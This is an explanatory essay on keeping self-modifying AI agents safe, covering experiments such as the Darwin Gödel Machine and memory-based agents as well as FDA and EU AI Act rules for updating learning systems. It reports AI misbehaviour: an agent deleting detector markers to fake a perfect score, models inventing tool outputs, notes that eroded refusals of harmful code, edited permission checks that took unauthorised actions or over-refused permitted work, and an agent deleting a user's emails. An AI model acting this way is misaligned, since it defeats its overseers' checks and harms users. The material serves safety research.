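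Logical induction is a theoretical result, not a practical way to check self-modifications. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. The algorithm forms beliefs but does not choose actions. The results on trust cover only its own later beliefs, so they give no assurance about a successor with a different design or aims.

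In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that chooses actions to maximise expected utility has no reason to modify itself. Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, it can't gain by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour from the start. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already settled every future action doesn't need to trust a successor it can't predict.

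An agent that makes each decision separately is more realistic, but it may have a good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red the other time, it expects an average of $4 from red and $2 from green, so it chooses red. It would do better to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

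Demski and colleagues' first theorem for agents of this kind therefore assumes that no such coordination problems arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. They then try narrower assumptions, such as that each self-modification changes only one other decision. However, a coding agent that rewrites its own program can change thousands of later decisions at once.

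## What experiments with self-improving agents show

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known systems in which a coding agent edits its own code. The system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with scores on coding tasks.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a frozen language model and gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, each round works like this:

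1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents get another 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

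The agents can't change the language model, the tests or the rule for picking parents.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents. The agent that scored 38% on those tasks scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark, although the starting agent scored almost the same on both sets of tasks.

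The score that gets an agent selected is a poor forecast of how it will do later. Suppose 80 agents each have a 30% chance of solving any task, and each tries 50 tasks. The luckiest will typically score about 46%, but its chance of solving any later task is still 30%. The effect should be smaller when all the agents try the same tasks, since some tasks are easy for everyone.

Much of the gain was real, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Progress slowed when the researchers made the original agent write all the changes, and also when they kept only the latest version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

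### A perfect score from a disabled detector

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to reduce a fault in which Claude falsely wrote that it had run a tool and made up the output. The program added markers to its record of every real tool use. If the markers appeared in text the model itself had written, the model was faking a tool use, and the agent lost points.

One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector had no markers left to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that such cheating happened more often when they didn't hide it.

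The test used only three tasks, but adding more wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have got a perfect score on any number of them. Reading the code change before accepting it would have revealed the problem.

For safety, the researchers ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and limited network access, monitored scores and code changes, and recorded which agent had produced each new one. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. This is weak evidence about other settings, since these agents had little opportunity to do anything but write code for a benchmark.

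### Changing how the agent improves itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to decide what an agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both. The tests stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing which agents to modify.

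The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on test tasks that the agents hadn't seen:

| Task | Starting agent | Original system | Original system, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
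| Paper review | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Robot reward | 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one. Hyperagents clearly beat the original system, but their lead over the version adapted by hand isn't statistically significant.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements by freezing them and giving them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best task agents made by the original meta agent had a median score of 0, while those made by meta agents from earlier runs had a median of 0.63. But when the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those from earlier runs reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.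 This is good evidence that skill at self-improvement can carry over to a new task, but not that improvement speeds up over time. In these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks never changed.

Some of the changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. In a further experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for picking parents, which began as random choice. Within a few rounds, all five runs produced formulas like the one UCT uses to choose moves. Someone who knew the standard methods could have guessed this, even without being able to predict the code.

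One version of a hyperagent accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. A check the hyperagent had written for itself flagged the lopsided answers, and a later version was right 63% of the time. The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes without general internet access and hid the test tasks from them. They warn that these precautions don't stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the scores it trains on.

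### Does one run predict the next?

Many agents improve only by taking notes. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) tested two note-taking methods on web-browsing tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves general lessons from successes and failures. The researchers ran each method three times and compared the results with those of the same agent without a memory.

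Runs differed a lot even without memory. On 180 GitLab tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the best and worst runs were 4.4 percentage points apart, and with ReasoningBank's memory the gap was 7.8 points. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, but in just 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These estimates of variation are rough because they come from only three runs. The effects of early luck can grow because each note the agent saves affects later tasks, and so later notes, but this doesn't show that the learning is chaotic.

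The order of the tasks mattered more. Without memory, the agent did each task separately, so the order made no difference, and it solved 54.8% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The table shows the results with memory.

| Method | Default order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The default order starts with easier tasks. ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain in that order could be chance, and three more runs didn't settle whether it was. In both random orders, the agent did worse with either kind of memory than with none. Two orders are a small sample, and shuffling didn't hurt ReasoningBank on another benchmark, VisualWebArena. Still, a developer who tested only the default order could have expected a small gain and got a 5-point loss. Trying a few random orders before release would have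 revealed the risk.

Ye and colleagues trace part of the problem to unstated goals and rules. One task was a request to "show me something" for teeth grinding. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop, but it gave general medical advice and failed. It then saved a note about asking patients for details before advising them. In other notes, it recommended sending commands directly to a website's software, which it had no way of doing.

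One harmful note came from a task the agent answered correctly. The task was to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university within an hour. The map page didn't load properly, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance, multiplied it by 1.3 and answered yes. It saved this shortcut and used it in later map tasks. The note would have passed a test that checked only whether the answer was right.

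The researchers then gave the model that writes the notes more information, including scoring criteria, error messages and a description of what the agent can do. This raised ReasoningBank's score to 52.7% in the first random order and by about 1 point in the second. Both scores were still below 54.8%, so unclear goals explain only part of the loss.

### Safety that fades during ordinary work

An agent's notes can also make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench for three rounds and write down strategies, without anyone trying to corrupt it. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own notes in the prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

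This is strong evidence that a safety result can become outdated without any change to the model's weights. The evidence that the lessons themselves caused the drop in refusals is weaker, because the comparison was with an agent that had no notes at all. Any long text about coding might have made refusals less likely. Either way, repeating the safety test with the notes in place would have revealed the drop before anyone used the notes, while another coding test could have missed it.

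Shao and colleagues also followed two small models that trained for 200 steps on problems the models had set themselves. The researchers measured safety every 10 steps and found a fairly steady decline. A developer taking the same measurements could have seen the trend and stopped training early. But 200 steps are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued or levelled off.

In another test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory showed that an easy response had earned good ratings. More than 60% of the time, leading models then chose an action that went against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote these memories, the figure measures how agents react to a misleading record, not how often they will create such a record on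 their own. A smaller simulation in which an agent gathered its own experience gave similar results.

### When the world changes after the test

Sometimes no test before an update could reveal the problem. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check whether an action is permitted. The original program checked with the service before every action. Language models repeatedly edited it to make it more efficient, for example by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The edited programs had to pass every test.

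After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new kind of permission that somebody could withdraw without changing the token's version number. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 now took unauthorised actions. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead. The original program and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. Every program had passed the earlier tests, so these differences did not show up in the earlier results.

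New tests exposed the failures but didn't always stop them. In 48 further runs, the researchers used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine to store and select programs. When the system kept using the old scores, it retained an unsafe program in 22 runs, even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores with the new tests, the system chose a program that was fully correct on them in all 48 runs. Three of these programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events, so the new tests had gaps too.

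A gate can also reject every proposal and leave a failing program running. This happened in 14 of 84 attempts to repair programs that were already unsafe, because the rule was to keep the current program unless a replacement passed. Going back to the original program restored safety every time. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. After six rounds of editing 42 unsafe programs, 14 were still unsafe, compared with one when the editors started from the original.

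The programs could still improve under these precautions. Those that went through full testing in every round ended up fully correct and cut the cost of running the service by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. But the tasks were small, the rules were exact, and the researchers could return to an original program they knew was correct. Developers of a general assistant usually don't have a version they know is correct.

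### Would the agent notice a failure?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues supplied new tests as soon as the rules changed. In ordinary use, someone or something has to notice the change first. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether agents write programs that can detect such changes.

The agents wrote programs for five domains and improved them over several rounds. Their instructions called for checks on whatever each program relied on. The programs then ran without the agents. The researchers changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did, and most of these changes came from separate sessions that hadn't seen the programs. A program counted as a failure if it lost more than half of its normal performance.

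For programs written by OpenAI's Codex, the table gives the share of failures that raised no alarm. The simple rule raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor learns what is normal from 20 ordinary runs and looks for anything unusual.

| Domain | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
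| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Running an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from apps) | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check never failed and raised no alarm, even though rescues fell to zero.

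Codex could fix most of these failures when called. Without being told what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all 92 in AppWorld and the online service. In simulated ten-day runs of failing Seaquest programs, doing nothing preserved 35% of the normal results, relying on the program's own checks preserved 46%, and using the general monitor preserved 81%. Combining the program's own checks with a perfect repairer would have added only 1 percentage point to the 46%.

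The general monitor is only a partial solution because it raised many false alarms. It raised alarms in 69% of the Seaquest cases where the program still worked well after a change, and it was useless in Craftax, where it raised alarms on 68% of normal days. The simple rule raised far fewer false alarms, but it needs a visible measure of success, which AppWorld doesn't provide.

The miss rates are uncertain because there were few programs and few kinds of change. In Kangaroo, the 95% interval for the miss rate of the programs' own checks runs from 13% to 91%, and in Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. Developers could run a similar rehearsal before release, and it would reveal many silent checks, but only for the kinds of change they thought to try.

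Cao and colleagues added one paragraph to Codex's instructions, explaining that only its checks would call it back. The share of failures it missed then fell from 69% to 6% in new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of failures. Before collecting the data, the researchers had written down 120 predictions, of which 69 held and 36 failed. One of the failed predictions was that Codex would keep missing failures after the explanation.

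## Approving in advance the changes a learning system may make

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for years. A program that looks for disease in scans can improve as its maker collects more scans, but the regulator has reviewed only the version it approved. Fully reviewing every update would delay useful improvements, but the original approval would soon be worthless if updates got no review. As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan states in advance which changes the maker wants to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

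### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials advised makers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. For example, a maker might retrain the device on new data of the same kind, let it accept images from another source, or adapt it to a group of patients for whom data were once scarce. The device must keep its intended use. The maker also says whether people or software will make each change, and whether all copies of the device will change the same way. For automatic changes, the officials suggested limiting how far an update can go.

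In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the device, measure its performance and release the update. The maker also specifies the results each change must achieve. The test data should be independent of the training data and, according to the FDA, should generally come from different sites.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. If a maker can apply any combination of three changes, the device has eight possible versions. Ten changes allow 1,024 versions, and twenty allow more than a million, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

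The officials illustrated the rules with an imaginary device that highlights possible cancers in live images, using a drug that makes them easier to see. Its plan lets the maker retrain it to detect cancers faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The middle row adds a case that follows from the same rules.

| Change | In the plan? | Meets the agreed standard? | What the maker must do |
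|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining makes detection 20% faster, with equivalent accuracy | Yes | Yes | Record the change and release it |
| Retraining makes detection faster but less accurate than the plan allows | Yes | No | Check whether it needs a new submission, which it probably does |
| The device will be used with a different dose of the drug | No | Not applicable | Make a new submission |

A maker that wants to change the plan itself will generally need a new submission too. Another rule stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be equivalent to the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker later produced under it.

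### A device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve and employs some of the researchers, updated the device under a plan the FDA had authorised. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If any of this information is missing, the device uses version 1.

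The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains are too small to show that version 2 is better. But the plan required only that it not be worse by 10 percentage points or more, and the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity (the share of sick patients identified) ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, which is good evidence that the update met its standard. The update didn't fix the device's main weakness, since both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal.

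A margin of 10 points could allow a large loss over many updates if the maker compared each version only with the one before. If every update lowered sensitivity by 4 points, each would pass a large enough test, but five of them would take sensitivity from 41% to 21%. Fibresolve's plan also required every update to meet the original device's standards, including a sensitivity above 30%, which would stop this decline by the third update. A fixed standard like this protects against gradual losses that can go undetected when a gate tests one change at a time.

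Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But a maker that reused those 300 patients to test dozens of candidate updates would tend to pick an update that scored well partly by luck, as happened with self-editing coding agents.

Fibresolve went from one fixed version to another. The FDA's guidance also covers generative AI and devices that keep learning automatically, but it has no specific recommendations for generative AI. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan of any kind, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

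### Systems that continue to learn under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

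Changes that a system makes by learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the documents for the first assessment. For example, the provider of a loan-scoring system might state that every month the system will adjust the weights of the same 40 facts about applicants and keep its error rate below 8%. New weights within those limits wouldn't require another assessment. If the system started using applicants' social media posts, the provider's plan wouldn't cover that change.

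Learning from real use can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system gives 60 of 100 interviews to graduates of one university, although they are no better than the other applicants. If employers hire the same share of interviewees from each university, 60% of the new employees will come from that one. If the system then learns from who was hired, it may favour that university's graduates even more. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to eliminate the risk of such biased loops or reduce it as far as possible. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can check whether it still complies.

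How well this works will depend on how precisely providers have to describe future changes. A description such as "the system will improve with use" would cover almost anything. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an artificialintelligenceact.eu paper by a group of companies and other early adopters, criticizes the Act's definition of a substantial modification as vague.

Practical experience can't settle this yet, because the rules for high-risk systems haven't taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation of 8 July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and lending. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the regulation's changes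 to the Act.

Medical devices must also comply with a separate EU regulation, under which an update may require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell AI models that never change. A fixed model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the regulation. Freyer and colleagues support this, but point out that a plan covers only changes that the maker can anticipate. It doesn't suit a diagnostic model that keeps learning from whatever data arrive, or an agent whose advice may change whenever a new paper appears in a database it searches, such as PubMed.

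### Proposals for systems whose changes nobody can list

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, consider systems meant to produce things nobody anticipated. The designer of such a system chooses the incentives and the environment rather than the product, and so has only indirect influence over what it produces. The paper compares two societies that want to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share, and they discover much less. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best balance between creativity and control, and they offer few firm recommendations.

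They do propose experiments that could show how much control is possible. In one, researchers run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies develop similar abilities, a developer might be able to list those abilities in advance. But even if none of 20 copies did anything harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm in another run would still be about 14%.

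Another proposal is to test whether a search can find good solutions without trying a dangerous one, such as discovering many ways for a robot to move without once driving it into a wall. The search would have to recognise a dangerous solution before running it. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that people, or models trained on people's preferences, could choose which products the search builds on. The historical evidence from selective breeding is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but an attempt to breed bees that made more honey produced "killer bees".

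Sheth and colleagues propose letting an agent explore only behaviours close to ones that people know to be safe, or giving it rules that it must never break. They also propose a "complexity budget", which would limit how much each product differs from the last so that reviewers can keep up. They want tests that change along with the system, and mandatory audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems.

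They argue that such systems face an unavoidable trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is the assistant OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its library of add-ons grew to over 5,400, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that safety can fall behind growth, but not that it must. If nobody was checking the add-ons, a basic automatic check might have made them much safer with hardly any loss of speed or novelty.

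### Would strict limits remove the benefit?

Some sceptics think that safety limits on open-ended systems would either fail or remove what makes the systems valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that studying the risks early could prevent excessive regulation later. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether the limits can work without removing that value.

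Ecoffet and colleagues give a version of the objection based on human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but people also pursue art, justice and knowledge, and many use contraception. Almost everything we value, they argue, exists because we went beyond what evolution selected for, so it may even be desirable for the agents that a search produces to go beyond the search's incentives. The argument is less reassuring to a designer, because people are judging the result of evolution by values they acquired during it. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would regard contraception as a serious failure.

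How much new behavior a limit rules out depends on what it restricts. The coin-tossing walker from the first section can reach only 101 positions if it has to stay within 50 units of its starting point, but it can keep reaching new ones forever if it only has to avoid negative numbers. Similarly, an agent that must never delete backups can write an unlimited variety of programs, but one that must stay close to known programs can't do much that is new.

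Developers can also let a search run freely in a sandbox and check only what leaves it. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to search for new algorithms, needed about a million attempts to find a better way of packing items into containers. Reviewing each attempt for one minute would have taken a person almost two years without a break, but people only had to check the result. The AI Act similarly exempts research and testing in general before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

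This approach works well when the product is a proof, a design or a program that stays fixed, but it doesn't help when the product is an agent that keeps learning from its users. A plan for a coding agent could list the files the agent may edit, but not everything those edits might do. The plan could let the agent save notes about programming and require it to keep passing programming tests. The agent whose own notes made it refuse far fewer harmful requests might have satisfied such a plan, because the harm appeared in a different kind of task.

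Developers could instead limit the amount of change. For example, they could freeze the agent and repeat all its tests once it has saved 100 new notes, or once its answers to a fixed set of questions have changed by more than 5%. They should measure the change from the last version that passed all the tests, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

The weakness of this method is that a very small change can matter a great deal. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on emails. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened the record and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Losing one sentence would have used very little of a budget based on the number of notes or edits. An email program that required the user's confirmation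 for every deletion would have prevented the damage, as long as the agent couldn't change that program.
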